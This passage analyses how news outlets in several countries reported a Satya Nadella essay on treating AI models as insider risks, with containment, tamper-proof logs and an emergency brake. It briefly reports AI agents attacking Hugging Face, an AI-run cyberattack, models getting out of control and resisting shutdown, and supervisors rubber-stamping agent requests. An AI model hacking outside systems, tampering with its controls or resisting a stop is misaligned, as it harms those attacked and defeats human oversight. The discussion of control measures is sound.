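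Both main themes also predate the incidents. In February 2023, Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft's CEO says A.I. could help humanity create a 'utopia'* that Nadella saw "runaway AI" as a potentially big problem. That October, Nadella discussed the ethics of AI with Mathias Döpfner, who heads the German publisher Axel Springer. Walia (2023) described the conversation in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella raises alarm on AI* as a warning about losing control of the technology. dpa may therefore have been right that Nadella worried about control but wrong to suggest that the hacking had caused the worry.

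Nadella's campaign for customers' control began before the break-ins. Fortune published *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier in the year, Nadella had told the Wall Street Journal that the AI giants could not keep promising mass job losses while demanding the power to build whatever they wanted. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* summed up Microsoft's answer as cheaper models, more control for customers and a pitch for the public's trust.

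The first of his seven rules also has a commercial history. In August, according to Windows Latest, he warned that a business relying on a single AI model might not "remain a firm". The Hugging Face break-in was already public, but he was worried about the business surviving, not about a model attacking anyone. In October he repeated the advice as one of his rules for containing an untrustworthy model.

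dpa therefore inferred the causal link, as did other journalists, including those at Bloomberg, who presented the essay alongside recent hacks. The incidents probably helped Nadella decide to present an existing argument as a matter of security, and they may have persuaded him to add the rule on disclosure. But nothing he wrote supports the stronger claim that alarm about hacking drove him to demand a brake. dpa could have avoided the inference by reporting that the essay came after the incidents but did not mention them.

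Constantin's 12 October article opens with Nadella's advice that companies should assume any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, and then gives his own reason for it.

In November Nadella repeated the advice at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney. Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that he told the audience to treat some models as insider risks and "surround them with very capable layers". Nadella mentioned no incident in that remark, but Neely noted that Google had days earlier described the first known cyberattack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, and thought the timing "could hardly have been sharper".

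## Indian coverage and the advice to companies

Within a day of the essay's publication, Indian news agencies reported it as security advice for companies. They said Nadella wanted companies to treat AI models as potential insider threats, stop relying on developers' assurances and build a way to halt a model. Neither of the two main agency reports mentions a threat to humanity.

### ANI, IANS and Bloomberg

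Webindia123 had the ANI report online by 9:01 on Sunday morning, Indian time. More than half of the report is quotation from the essay. It opens with Nadella's closing line, that the most trustworthy system will be the one "that enables us to trust the model the least", and then follows his argument about responsibility and outside controls. ANI mentioned no hacking incident and didn't use the phrase "emergency brake". It came closest with "reliable containment shutoffs" in a list near the end. Nadella himself spent only two sentences on the brake, so the omission is less strange than it seems beside the other headlines.

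IANS made the brake its main news. Its report, which Prokerala published at 10:30 the same morning, presents the facts in the same order as the Bloomberg text that Deccan Chronicle printed on 13 October. Both begin with the advice to companies, followed by the developers' assurances, the quoted rule on containment and finally the incidents.

IANS had probably seen Bloomberg's report, because its story calls the developers "Anthropic PBC" and "OpenAI Inc.", full company names that financial news agencies often use but general ones seldom do. Business Standard's explainer of 12 October, *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* (2026), also links to an earlier story with almost the same headline as Bloomberg's. Bloomberg's version had therefore probably reached Indian readers before Deccan Chronicle printed it.

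Bloomberg wrote that the brake would "prevent agentic models from going rogue", while IANS wrote that it halts models "if they behave unexpectedly". The IANS wording is better, because a brake stops something that is already happening, and "rogue" suggests a model with purposes of its own, which Nadella did not assume. But even this wording is narrower than the essay, because Nadella wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any time. The medical supplies wholesaler, for example, might pause a well-behaved agent because a manufacturer had just gone bankrupt.

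Bloomberg and IANS both used the false police tip and the hacking of outsiders as examples. Bloomberg presented them as a range, with the tip at the mild end. IANS listed them together, so its readers could not tell that the tip involved a web form while the hacking included break-ins to companies' servers. IANS also left out Hugging Face, dpa's main example. After one paragraph on the incidents, it returned to Nadella's advice, whereas dpa went on to discuss human extinction.

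ANI, IANS and Bloomberg all changed Nadella's "insider risks" to "insider threats". Security specialists often use "risk" for anything an insider might do wrong, including by accident, and "threat" for the more dangerous cases, especially deliberate ones. Nadella had not assumed malice. ANI kept his reason for the comparison, but IANS dropped it and so didn't explain to readers why a company should regard its own software as a threat.

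### The "kill switch"

The phrase "kill switch" entered the Indian coverage through IANS, which wrote that the incidents had intensified discussions about the need for "an effective AI kill switch". IANS did not say who was having these discussions, and it did not attribute the phrase to Nadella. Prokerala's headline used "emergency brake" instead.

A day later Free Press Journal ran the same text under a headline in which Nadella urges companies "To Build AI Kill Switches", and the summary beneath it repeats the claim. The headline writer took a phrase from the article's background and presented it as Nadella's demand.

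The change matters because a kill switch normally ends something for good. Nadella asked for the ability to "pause or shut down" a model, and pausing may be the more useful option. If the wholesaler's shift manager can hold an odd-looking order for ten minutes, check it and let the agent continue, she'll probably use the control often. She would hesitate to use one that ended the job. Nadella's own metaphor partly explains the change, since people don't pull an emergency brake lightly, but a train can continue afterwards.

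Free Press Journal's headline for the ANI report was also more dramatic than the text. The paper wrote that Nadella "Warns Of Superintelligence Risks", but the article was about permissions and activity logs.

### What Indian journalists wrote themselves

Indian journalists seem to have added little to the agencies' reports, and Indian opinion writers even less. The most substantial piece is the Business Standard explainer by Sweta Kumari in New Delhi. She writes that companies give agents access to email, customer records, source code and financial systems. Her main worry is that an agent with permission for its task could still make a wrong decision or expose information, even if it hasn't escaped and nobody has attacked it.

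Kumari also explains Nadella's most abstract idea, the separation of intelligence from authority, better than he did. She writes that a model may recommend a transaction without having the power to approve or execute it. At the wholesaler, the agent could prepare the payment for a shipment of gloves, but an accountant would release the money.

Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* (2026) takes its headline from a different problem, one opaque model monitoring another. This is sensible for a business magazine, because a company that buys a second model to supervise the first may think it has solved the problem.

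The Indian business press had been following Nadella's campaign for months, which may help explain how it read the October essay. In July, Raj (2026) told Business Standard's readers in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks* that companies adopting AI risked giving away valuable knowledge. In September, Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported his call for businesses to control their own data. Readers of these articles already knew him as someone who advised companies about their AI suppliers, while the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's readers read about him during a run of stories about AI hacking.

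Publications for people who run businesses tended to read Nadella's call as advice for businesses, in India and elsewhere. Constantin's article describes the seven rules as being for "running AI models inside companies", and Dobler's headline in Dr. Web assigned the brake to the operators.

### Companies as the actors

The Indian reports focused on the need for a company to keep control of the agents it chooses to use, mostly by managing access and records, while dpa wrote more broadly about the need for humans to keep control of AI. Managers could act on the Indian reports right away, but few readers could do anything about the fear that AI might destroy humanity.

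The best argument for the Indian reading is that it stays closest to Nadella's audience, the companies that deploy models. He twice writes "inside the enterprise". He wants "orgs" to determine for themselves what a model can do, and when he writes that a provider's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility", "us" means these companies. The practices he recommends are the daily work of a corporate security department. ANI could make its case almost entirely from quotations, whereas dpa's reading depends on a motive that the essay does not state.

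ANI and IANS both simplified the essay by leaving out Nadella's demand that models' written reasoning be open to view. He called this the starting point, and only developers can meet it. Without it, the essay looks like advice only to companies. But both agencies covered the disclosure of failures across the industry, and ANI quoted his call for industry standards, so their readers could still see that he was asking for more than better practices within each firm.

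### Microsoft's interest in the advice

If the essay is advice to companies, it matters that Microsoft sells AI to them. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) made this point on 11 October, writing that the world's biggest seller of workplace AI had told customers to treat the product as a potential mole and had left them with the cost and the liability. It guessed that building the brake would probably not be Microsoft's job.

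The guess may be too generous to Microsoft, which can build the brake and sell it. In November 2025 it announced Agent 365, a service that keeps a register of a company's agents, limits what they can reach and monitors what they do. The title of Nadella's essay is also very close to the name of another Microsoft product, Insider Risk Management, which looks for signs that employees are leaking or stealing data.

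The complaint about liability is weaker, because legal liability depends on contracts and the law, and an essay can't move it from a seller to a buyer. But Nadella wrote as a deployer throughout, although Microsoft is also a provider. By his own argument, Microsoft's customers should not rely on its assurances either.

#### The June essay

Nadella had published two essays that summer on companies' dependence on a few AI developers. The first, published on the weekend of 13 and 14 June, compared AI with early globalisation, when outsourcing improved overall economic figures but hollowed out industries, with lasting social and political effects. Business Today (2026) quoted his fear of a world in which every company was "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". Moore (2026) reported the same warning for TechRadar in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow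 out entire industries'*.

Nadella's alternative was a "frontier ecosystem", in which many businesses, industries and countries share the value that AI creates. A week later he was arguing that AI should become a commodity, according to Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026). Its headline named OpenAI and Anthropic as the firms whose dominance he opposed. Microsoft had invested in both, but a company that builds products on other firms' models gains when those models become cheap and interchangeable.

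#### The July essay

The second essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", followed on 12 July. PPC Land counted 6.2 million views of it on X. The title refers to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until the seller reveals it, but by then the buyer has it for nothing. Nadella argued that with AI, the buyer gives information away instead. The wholesaler has to tell the model how it prices its goods and which manufacturers deliver late, or the model's advice will be useless. When the staff correct the model's mistakes, they reveal still more.

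He wanted protection for this knowledge comparable to patents. In the meantime, according to ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model*, he advised companies to:

- write and control their own tests of what counts as a good answer
- keep ownership of the decisions and feedback that their use of AI produces
- let models learn from real work in a private environment
- keep the software that directs the work separate from any single model, so that they can switch models

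The last item is the clearest link to October. In July, Nadella recommended separating the model from the surrounding software so that a company could change suppliers, and in October he proposed a similar separation to stop a model from tampering with its own controls. A company could buy much the same set-up for either reason, and Microsoft would benefit from selling it. Nolan had noted in July that Microsoft sold exactly the kind of private cloud environment and switching software Nadella was recommending, and called him "a bit self-serving".

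The October advice also fits poorly with the July complaint that companies were paying twice for AI, because a customer who follows both essays may pay Microsoft once for an agent and again for the controls around it.

### Whether the advice is sound anyway

Several critics of the summer essays thought Nadella was both self-interested and right. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, pointed out in June that Microsoft owns the systems that already hold companies' data and permissions, and where agents are increasingly supposed to work under supervision. She wrote that Microsoft's belief in ecosystems was therefore no surprise, but that its chief executive was "probably right". The newsletter unhypedai, in *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, accepted the warning as real and added that Microsoft could not let a few developers collect all the value, because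 it would then depend too heavily on them.

The supporters Business Standard named in October were not impartial either. Mustafa Suleyman works for Nadella, and Aaron Levie runs Box, which stores and manages documents for the same kind of business customer.

In *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, Singh found the July argument sound but noted that it came from the chief executive with the most to lose if companies' knowledge ended up outside his cloud. He wrote that buyers should notice which parts of the argument still hold "when the messenger changes", which is a better test than counting supporters.

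Much of the October advice matches steps that others took for reasons other than helping Microsoft's sales. After the July incidents, the UK AI Security Institute, which has no agent software to sell, and OpenAI both tightened their own controls in similar ways.

The rule against depending on one model looks more like a sales pitch, because Microsoft offers its customers models from several developers. But the rule also has independent support. Nolan reported in July that the US government had blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models, and that this had made companies think about using more than one supplier.

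The advice is weaker on dependence on Microsoft itself. Nadella's rule on independent audits covers models, not the companies that supply them, so a business could run its agents, logs and emergency brake on Microsoft's software and still comply. ITPro's report on American technology managers suggests that leaving would also be difficult, since they said they were choosing Azure mainly to avoid fees. An adviser with nothing to sell would probably have extended the audit rule to suppliers.

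## Russian coverage and the idea of braking AI development

On 11 October several Russian outlets grouped Nadella with the technology leaders who wanted AI development to slow down. The business newspaper Kommersant did so in its headline, the technology site 3DNews in its opening, and the magazine Profile through the other news it placed beside the essay. Nadella had used the image of a brake, which people had already been using for a month to mean slowing the whole industry.

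### Kommersant

Kommersant's headline, *Глава Microsoft призвал использовать «аварийный тормоз» в разработке ИИ* (2026), translates as "Head of Microsoft calls for using an 'emergency brake' in the development of AI". But the article describes a brake that lets "the relevant specialists" pause or stop a model while it is carrying out a task. That phrase is close to Nadella's "authorized person", and closer than dpa's "a human".

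The Russian headline is also more ambiguous than the translation. Kommersant's word for development, "разработка" (razrabotka), usually means designing and building something. Russian has another word, "развитие" (razvitie), for the general progress of a technology. A Russian reader could therefore take the headline to mean that developers should include a brake when they build AI systems.

Kommersant probably meant that. Its first lines closely follow a report that the American broadcaster CNBC had published the day before, in the same order and with the same long quotation. *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies* (Heer, 2026) reproduces CNBC's opening, in which Nadella wants AI systems "to be built with" containment, independent controls and an emergency brake. "In the development of AI" looks like a headline writer's shorthand for this. The page's browser-tab title is accurate, and has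 Nadella calling for an emergency brake "in AI systems". Even so, anyone who saw only the main headline in a news feed could easily have thought he wanted to brake AI development.

The middle of the article is less reliable. Kommersant wrote that a security system should check a model's answers for "hidden threats, toxicity or hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) and strictly limit the model's access to critical infrastructure. Nadella did not mention toxicity, hallucinations or infrastructure. He referred to "mission-critical actions", meaning those a business depends on, and Kommersant may have misread this as a reference to infrastructure. The newspaper did not put the sentence in quotation marks, but it appears between two sentences about Nadella's views, so most readers will have attributed it to him.

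These additions change the advice, because a filter for toxicity or hallucinations checks a model's text, while Nadella was mainly concerned with its actions. The medical supplies wholesaler's agent could write polite, accurate emails and still order a million syringes.

Kommersant also reported that Nadella wanted companies to treat "advanced and closed" models as insider risks. He had written "frontier closed and open weight models". Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. By leaving these models out, Kommersant made the essay look like a complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic, although Nadella wanted the same limits on open-weight models.

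The last paragraph of Kommersant's article describes the essay as another warning from the heads of technology companies and AI developers, and names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. It adds that advanced models have repeatedly got out of control in the past six months. All of this is fair, and the paragraph calls the essay a warning, not a demand for slower development. But all three men had made or supported such a demand, so a reader who had misread the headline as one would take the ending as confirmation.

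### 3DNews and Profile

3DNews went further and opened by attributing to Nadella a call for emergency braking of AI's development, which he never made. Its headline, about a handbrake built into AI, was closer to the essay, though Nadella wanted the controls outside the model. 3DNews also reported that the American technology site The Verge was sceptical of the essay.

Герцен's article in Profile is titled *Cоздать "аварийный тормоз" для ИИ призвал глава Microsoft* ("Head of Microsoft calls for the creation of an 'emergency brake' for AI"). Its three-sentence summary reports that Nadella wants models isolated so that a person can stop them at any moment. It also reports a warning from a commission of the medical journal The Lancet that AI and nuclear conflict could drive humanity to extinction by 2100, and Trump's rejection of calls to slow the development of AI.

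A reader will naturally connect the three sentences, so that Nadella appears to be offering a way to prevent extinction that the president refuses, though Герцен does not claim that Nadella agreed with the commission or argued with Trump. Nadella had asked the government for nothing, so Trump had nothing to refuse. Nadella had even used Trump's preferred name for the technology, which would be an odd choice for someone joining a campaign that Trump opposed.

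### The calls for a slowdown

The campaign began in the summer. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI.

By September politicians were also calling for limits on AI. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 11 September that laboratory staff, American lawmakers and the EU had all done so that week. Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction.

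Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly so that the means of controlling them could catch up, as אדלסון (2026) reported in *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* on 12 September. Amodei's two reasons were recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a stronger one, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He admitted that Anthropic had had its own incidents. אדלסון counted among them the use of Claude by Iranians and Houthis to develop weapons.

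Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google soon backed the calls for a slower pace, according to Deccan Chronicle. Jæger reported that Altman and Musk spoke out after Jacob Coxen, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest. Coxen feared that AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade.

By 15 September, Trump had dismissed experts' fears about AI as a hoax, according to the Polish Geekweek report *AI może zgotować koniec ludzkości. Trump uznał obawy ekspertów za mistyfikację*.

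Russian journalists had already described this dispute in terms of braking. In *ИИ-паника не сходит с первых полос мировых СМИ* ("AI panic stays on the front pages of the world's media"), published on 14 September 2026, the business site BFM.ru wrote that the leaders of the American AI industry wanted to ease off, while Trump and his allies demanded that nobody "тормозить" (brake) the race. The verb comes from "тормоз" (a brake), the word Kommersant and Profile used a month later for Nadella's proposal. Readers who had seen the September coverage had good reason to assume that his proposal was also about the pace of AI.

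English speakers used the image too. Svitlyk (2026) wrote in *Why have the heads of the biggest AI companies started talking* that a year earlier people had mostly asked which company would be first to release the next, more powerful model, but that the conversation was now "about hitting the brakes".

### Nadella's support for a slower pace

The best evidence for the Russian reading is Nadella's 13 September response to the debate on X. He supported "deliberate pacing" to give developers time to get alignment right. He also backed having independent evaluators work inside the developers' laboratories. Amodei had proposed this, and Altman had said that OpenAI would adopt the idea, according to InternetUA's *Гендиректор Microsoft Наделла закликав до виваженого розвитку ШІ* (2026).

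The next evening, Nadella sent his staff a memo on whether the industry was moving too fast. In it he warned that companies had to take the time to make their technology safe, according to Sina's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告* (2026). So by mid-September he had sided, at least in part, with the people who wanted a slower pace, and a journalist who remembered this in October had some reason to expect him to do so again.

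However, the Chinese business site Huxiu argued in *2026年9月AI巨头呼吁为前沿AI发展减速 微软发布《Humanist AI Code of Conduct》* (2026) that Microsoft did not simply favour slowing down. In Huxiu's account, Nadella accepted that models would become more powerful and wanted AI to spread quickly, provided that people and businesses kept control. Huxiu called this both a safety position and a very practical commercial strategy.

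Huxiu also expected that banks and hospitals would not accept an agent just because it was clever. They would want limits on its permissions, records of its behaviour, audits and the ability to stop it at any time. Nadella's October rules included most of these requirements. He had developed his September theme of control but dropped the other theme, pace.

On 14 September, Microsoft's AI division published a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, with principles for the models it builds. Huxiu reported that Microsoft would accept less general and less autonomous models rather than pursue a superintelligence that might get round its safety limits. This is much closer to a restraint on development than anything in the October essay, and it would have supported the Russian reading better.

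The draft also requires that people can interrupt, correct or shut down a model at any time without the model resisting. The emergency brake Nadella called for in October is a sensible addition because it has to work on a model that does resist.

Nadella had joined what Jæger called a "chorus" of worried AI executives, and Kommersant was right to call his essay another warning. But he asked for something different from Altman and Musk, who, Jæger recalled, had wanted slower development. Jæger correctly described Nadella's request as a way for an authorised person to shut down a model.

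### The difference between stopping a model and slowing development

If the wholesaler's shift manager stops the agent, no more orders go out. But the developer keeps training its next model, and the wholesaler can buy that model as soon as it is released.

If all the developers instead agreed to wait six months before training anything stronger, the wholesaler's current agent would keep running. If it had started ordering the wrong gloves and nobody could halt it, it might keep ordering them the whole time.

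A company can also use a brake on its own, with some late deliveries as a result. But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that do not, so a slowdown requires either an agreement between developers or a government to impose it. This is why the employees who signed the July letter wanted an international effort.

The brake would also do little about Amodei's concern that models are improving faster than people are learning to control them, because stopping an agent in a warehouse doesn't change how fast models improve. A reliable brake might even speed up the spread of AI, because businesses will hand more work to an agent they can stop. That would suit Microsoft and fit Nadella's wish for AI to spread quickly.

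A slowdown does little about models already in use, such as the open-weight models that Kommersant left out. Once the wholesaler has downloaded one, its developer cannot easily take it back, but the shift manager can still turn it off.

The two kinds of brake overlap inside a developer's own laboratory. If agents are doing the research for the next model, stopping them delays that model. OpenAI's pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face incident was a brake on development in the ordinary sense. But Nadella's rules were mainly for companies that use models, not the laboratories that train them. 3DNews was therefore wrong about what he had asked for, and Kommersant's headline was at best careless.

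Nadella returned to the subject in an interview with the YouTube channel 20VC, which InternetUA's *Пастка масштабування* (2026) covered on 30 October. He recalled a hypothesis from 2018 and 2019 that alignment would emerge on its own as models grew. He admitted that it had not, and that the problem had turned out to be much harder. That is a good reason to want slower development, but Nadella instead repeated his October advice on containment.

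### Russian reports that avoided the confusion

Some Russian journalists read the essay correctly from the start. The gaming site PlayGround.ru published *Сатья Наделла предупредил об опасности ИИ-агентов и потребовал оставить людям кнопку отключения* ("Satya Nadella warned of the danger of AI agents and demanded that people keep an off button"). The article's summary describes advice to companies about models that an attacker may already control.

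The fullest account, Antipov's *Microsoft хочет создать «стоп-кран» для сверхинтеллекта* (2026), appeared on the security site SecurityLab.ru on 12 October. Antipov called the brake a "стоп-кран", the handle that passengers in a Russian train pull in an emergency. This is a better image than 3DNews's handbrake because the handle stops one train and leaves the rest of the railway running. The headline translates as "Microsoft wants to create an emergency brake for superintelligence", which overstates what Nadella announced. Antipov explains in the article that Nadella announced no product, launch date or finished industry standard.

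Antipov presents the essay as a design for security systems. He gives permissions, records and independent checks as much space as the brake, and writes that control should not come down to a single button. He finds a partial example in the AI containers Microsoft released for Windows 11 that month, in which the operating system, not the agent, limits access to files and the network.

Antipov also raised a practical difficulty that Nadella had not discussed. Citing recent research, he wrote that people who supervise fast-moving agents soon start approving requests automatically. They will then probably approve even a request they should have stopped.

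## The criticism that the wording was new and the substance was not

Some of Nadella's critics had few objections to his advice. Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy from Calgary, disliked the name Nadella used for the technology. The technology site The Verge found many of Nadella's suggestions familiar. These complaints are separate, because Heer did not discuss whether the suggestions were new, and they would be just as familiar if Nadella had called the technology "artificial intelligence".

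### Trump's campaign for "super intelligence"

President Trump introduced "super intelligence" as his new name for AI in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported the same day that official documents would use the name. Trump said it "sounds much better", according to *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times. He also argued that the usual name made the technology seem "fake", dpa wrote. AFP explained that he wanted to put a positive spin on AI as worries about its security and anger over data centres grew.

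Trump had asked users of his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people answered and 65 per cent of them backed the winner, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026).

Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September after a White House summit with technology executives. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that technology leaders also signed a separate accord. The order directs federal agencies to use the new term in their communications, websites, reports and policy papers, but existing laws keep the old term until Congress amends them.

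The order contains no penalty and defines "super intelligence" by the existing legal definition of AI, as Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Trump*. The new term therefore covers exactly what the old one did in federal documents. That may change, since the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to The News International.

The term "super intelligence" already had a specialist meaning. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised it as the name for an intellect that greatly surpasses human abilities in almost every area. Under the order, a federal agency would have to use the term even for a program that suggests replies to emails, which does not meet that definition.

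The campaign became more aggressive in October. On the 4th, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Two days later, the Justice Department told its staff to use the term "Super Intelligence", including in court filings "when appropriate". On 8 October, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", but he did not explain what would happen to them.

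The White House itself was still using the old term. Scribner found it on the website of its science office and on AI.gov, the government's site on the subject. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announcing the order appeared under a menu with the item "Lead the World in AI". A government chatbot, however, corrected an Axios reporter who asked it about AI.

#### The companies that changed their names

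Private companies did not have to follow, but several did. When a user on X asked Elon Musk whether he would rename his company SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change," but gave no date. The company had been called SpaceXAI only since July.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, acted faster. On 9 October he announced that AIForce, a product Salesforce had unveiled on 15 September, was now called SIForce. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) described the product as a layer of software that connects a company's data and workflows to AI tools.

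AFP reported that Meta was also adopting the term. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos told Fox News that he liked it because "artificial" was not very flattering. OpenAI, Scale AI and Character AI declined to comment.

Nadella published his essay the day after Benioff's announcement and two days after the "enemy" post.

### Heer's charge of appeasement

Heer responded on 11 October with a short post calling Nadella and Benioff "toadies". He wrote that there was no legal or moral requirement to give up the term "artificial intelligence", unless one was trying to appease "a dumb and unpopular administration". He also called both men "truly spineless". The post links to an earlier one criticising Musk over the same renaming.

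CNBC reported that Nadella had called for controls on "advanced artificial intelligence systems". Heer quoted the report and objected, correctly, that the word "artificial" does not appear in the essay. dpa, IANS and Constantin also summarised the essay in terms of AI, so many people who read about it in the news would not have noticed what had annoyed Heer.

dpa did at least tell its readers. The last part of its report, in the version that the Ostfriesen-Zeitung printed, has the sub-heading "Auch Nadella schwenkt auf ‚Superintelligenz‘" ("Nadella, too, switches to 'super intelligence'"). It describes Trump's remark about enemies and Musk's planned renaming, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusion. The word "auch" (too) puts Nadella in a line of people giving way to the president, but dpa did not accuse him of appeasement.

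#### How often Nadella used the term

dpa and Heer describe the essay differently. According to dpa, Nadella used "Superintelligenz" "durchweg" (throughout). Heer counted four uses of "super intelligence" and wrote that Nadella otherwise simply referred to the technology as "intelligence".

The essay mostly supports Heer. Nadella put "Super Intelligence" in the title and used it twice in the first four paragraphs. He then wrote about "what intelligence does on our behalf" and "the supply of intelligence", with no adjective, before shortening the term to "SI". dpa was right only if it meant that he never went back to the old term, not that he used the new one every time.

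Neither mentioned "model", the word Nadella used most. It is more precise than either name because companies give access to particular models, not to intelligence in general. Using it also avoids terms on which the president has an opinion.

Heer thought Nadella had dropped the adjective because what he was doing was "obvious and embarrassing", but this is a guess. "The supply of artificial intelligence" would have been clumsy at any time, and a writer embarrassed by the new term would be unlikely to have put it in his title.

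The change was almost certainly deliberate, though. In mid-September, before Trump's speech, a headline in the Free Press Journal quoted Nadella as saying that "the AI we build" had to help humanity and stay under human control. Four weeks later he wrote 800 words without using the term "AI". The title of his piece also ends with "the Super Intelligence Era", which closely follows the name of Trump's order. Benioff had announced the day before that "the era of Super Intelligence is here".

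### Whether the name matters

Nadella gave no reason for the change, so appeasement is an inference, though a likely one. Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government, and a chief executive in that position may see two words as an easy way to avoid a quarrel. Many shareholders would agree with him, and the choice would be prudent even though it was appeasement.

The new name also made the essay harder to understand, a problem Heer did not mention. In September Nadella had discussed superintelligence as something companies might pursue, and said any such pursuit had to remain under human control. In October he wrote about "today's Super Intelligence systems", meaning models that businesses already use. A reader who remembered the September statement could reasonably have concluded that Microsoft thought superintelligence already existed.

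Some headlines made the confusion worse. FinanzNachrichten wrote of "Unleashed superintelligence", and SecurityLab.ru of an emergency brake "for superintelligence". A manager at the medical supplies wholesaler might well read such a headline, decide that the essay was about a future system and leave the ordering agent's access unchanged. This confusion is a more serious fault than flattery because the essay was meant to persuade ordinary companies to check their permissions.

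None of this affects whether the rules are sound. A log that the agent cannot alter works equally well whatever the company calls the agent, and Heer did not object to the log. A defender of Nadella could add that Trump had dismissed experts' fears about AI as a hoax, and that officials in Washington were more likely to listen to an essay about the technology's dangers if it used the president's word. That defence is weaker because Nadella did not ask Washington for anything.

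### The Verge and the familiar suggestions

3DNews relayed to Russian readers The Verge's view that many of Nadella's suggestions echoed those of others in the industry. But The Verge thought he went somewhat further than they did on containment.

The Verge's criticism is milder than "nothing new". It leaves open that some suggestions did not echo anyone, and it partly exempts one of the seven rules, the one that includes the emergency brake. The criticism therefore applies most to the other six rules and least to the brake, which was the subject of most headlines.

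Nadella had said much the same of the security practices he was recommending, writing, "This isn't new!" He presented only their use on AI as recent, which he thought companies were "now beginning" to attempt.

Critics who show that the practices are old therefore prove what Nadella had already admitted. The remaining dispute is whether others had applied them to AI models before he did, and The Verge's comment about the industry suggests they had.

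His title, "In the Super Intelligence Era", suggests that new machines need new rules, but the text argues that companies should use rules they already have. A plainer title, such as "Treat AI models like staff", would have been more accurate and given both sets of critics less to object to.

#### Similar complaints elsewhere

Kommersant and Jæger had both placed the essay in a run of warnings from technology executives. Unlike The Verge, they meant only that the alarm was familiar and did not judge whether Nadella's rules were original.

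Neither dpa nor the IANS report on Prokerala took up the question.

Among writers for security specialists, Antipov came closest to criticizing the substance when he pointed out that Nadella had announced no product or launch date. But a proposal can be original without a launch date, and Antipov took this one seriously as a design. The Business Index had raised a separate objection, that customers would have to pay for the controls.

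Huxiu's September article is more useful to the critics, although it was published before Nadella's essay and so was not a criticism of it. The business site listed most of the same requirements for banks and hospitals a month before he did, which suggests they were not hard to think of.

### Whether it matters that the rules were familiar

Security advice does not have to be original, and companies would be right to distrust advice that nobody had tried. Nadella's critics would do better to ask why companies give AI models so much access if they have known for decades how to limit an insider's access.

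The wholesaler probably gave its agent so much access because limits are a nuisance. It bought the agent to save time, and an agent that can read every mailbox, change any order and pay any invoice saves more time than one that has to ask permission. Each check Nadella recommends reduces that saving. The manager who granted the access had probably heard of limited privileges and decided that they were not worth the trouble, so reminding her of the principle will not change her decision.

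Nadella says little about this trade-off and does not explain which checks are worthwhile or which a small firm could skip. One worked example that included the delays would have been more useful to managers than his seven principles.

Even so, repetition by the right person can have an effect. The wholesaler's security officer may have been asking for a spending limit on the agent since the spring, and losing the argument to colleagues who wanted orders to go out faster. After 10 October she could tell them that the head of Microsoft agreed with her, even though he would like them to use more agents. Her colleagues could more easily have ignored a consultant who made the same point, because consultants are paid to find risks.

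The admission also matters because it came from a supplier. Customers can now quote Nadella when Microsoft's own sales staff offer them an assurance instead of an audit.

This defence has limits, because Nadella does not have to rely on persuasion as a blogger or a security officer does. He runs the company that sets its products' defaults. Microsoft could ship every agent with narrow permissions, full logging and a working stop control already switched on, so that a busy manager would have to make an effort to remove them, but he did not promise that in the essay.

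## How much of the proposal was new

The Verge was right that many of Nadella's suggestions were familiar. Each of his seven rules has a predecessor, although the last one, on sharing failures, matches its predecessor only loosely. It matters more whether anyone had to follow the older rules, and whether Microsoft did anything new after 10 October.

Most of the proposal's predecessors come from the US standards agency, the EU and Microsoft itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out an approach called "zero trust" in 2020, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* already gave security chiefs much of Nadella's practical advice. It refers them to an older piece, *How to deploy AI safely*, by Yonatan Zunger, the company's deputy security chief for AI. Two less closely related predecessors are the guidance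 that US bank regulators issued in 2011 on checking financial models and the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018.

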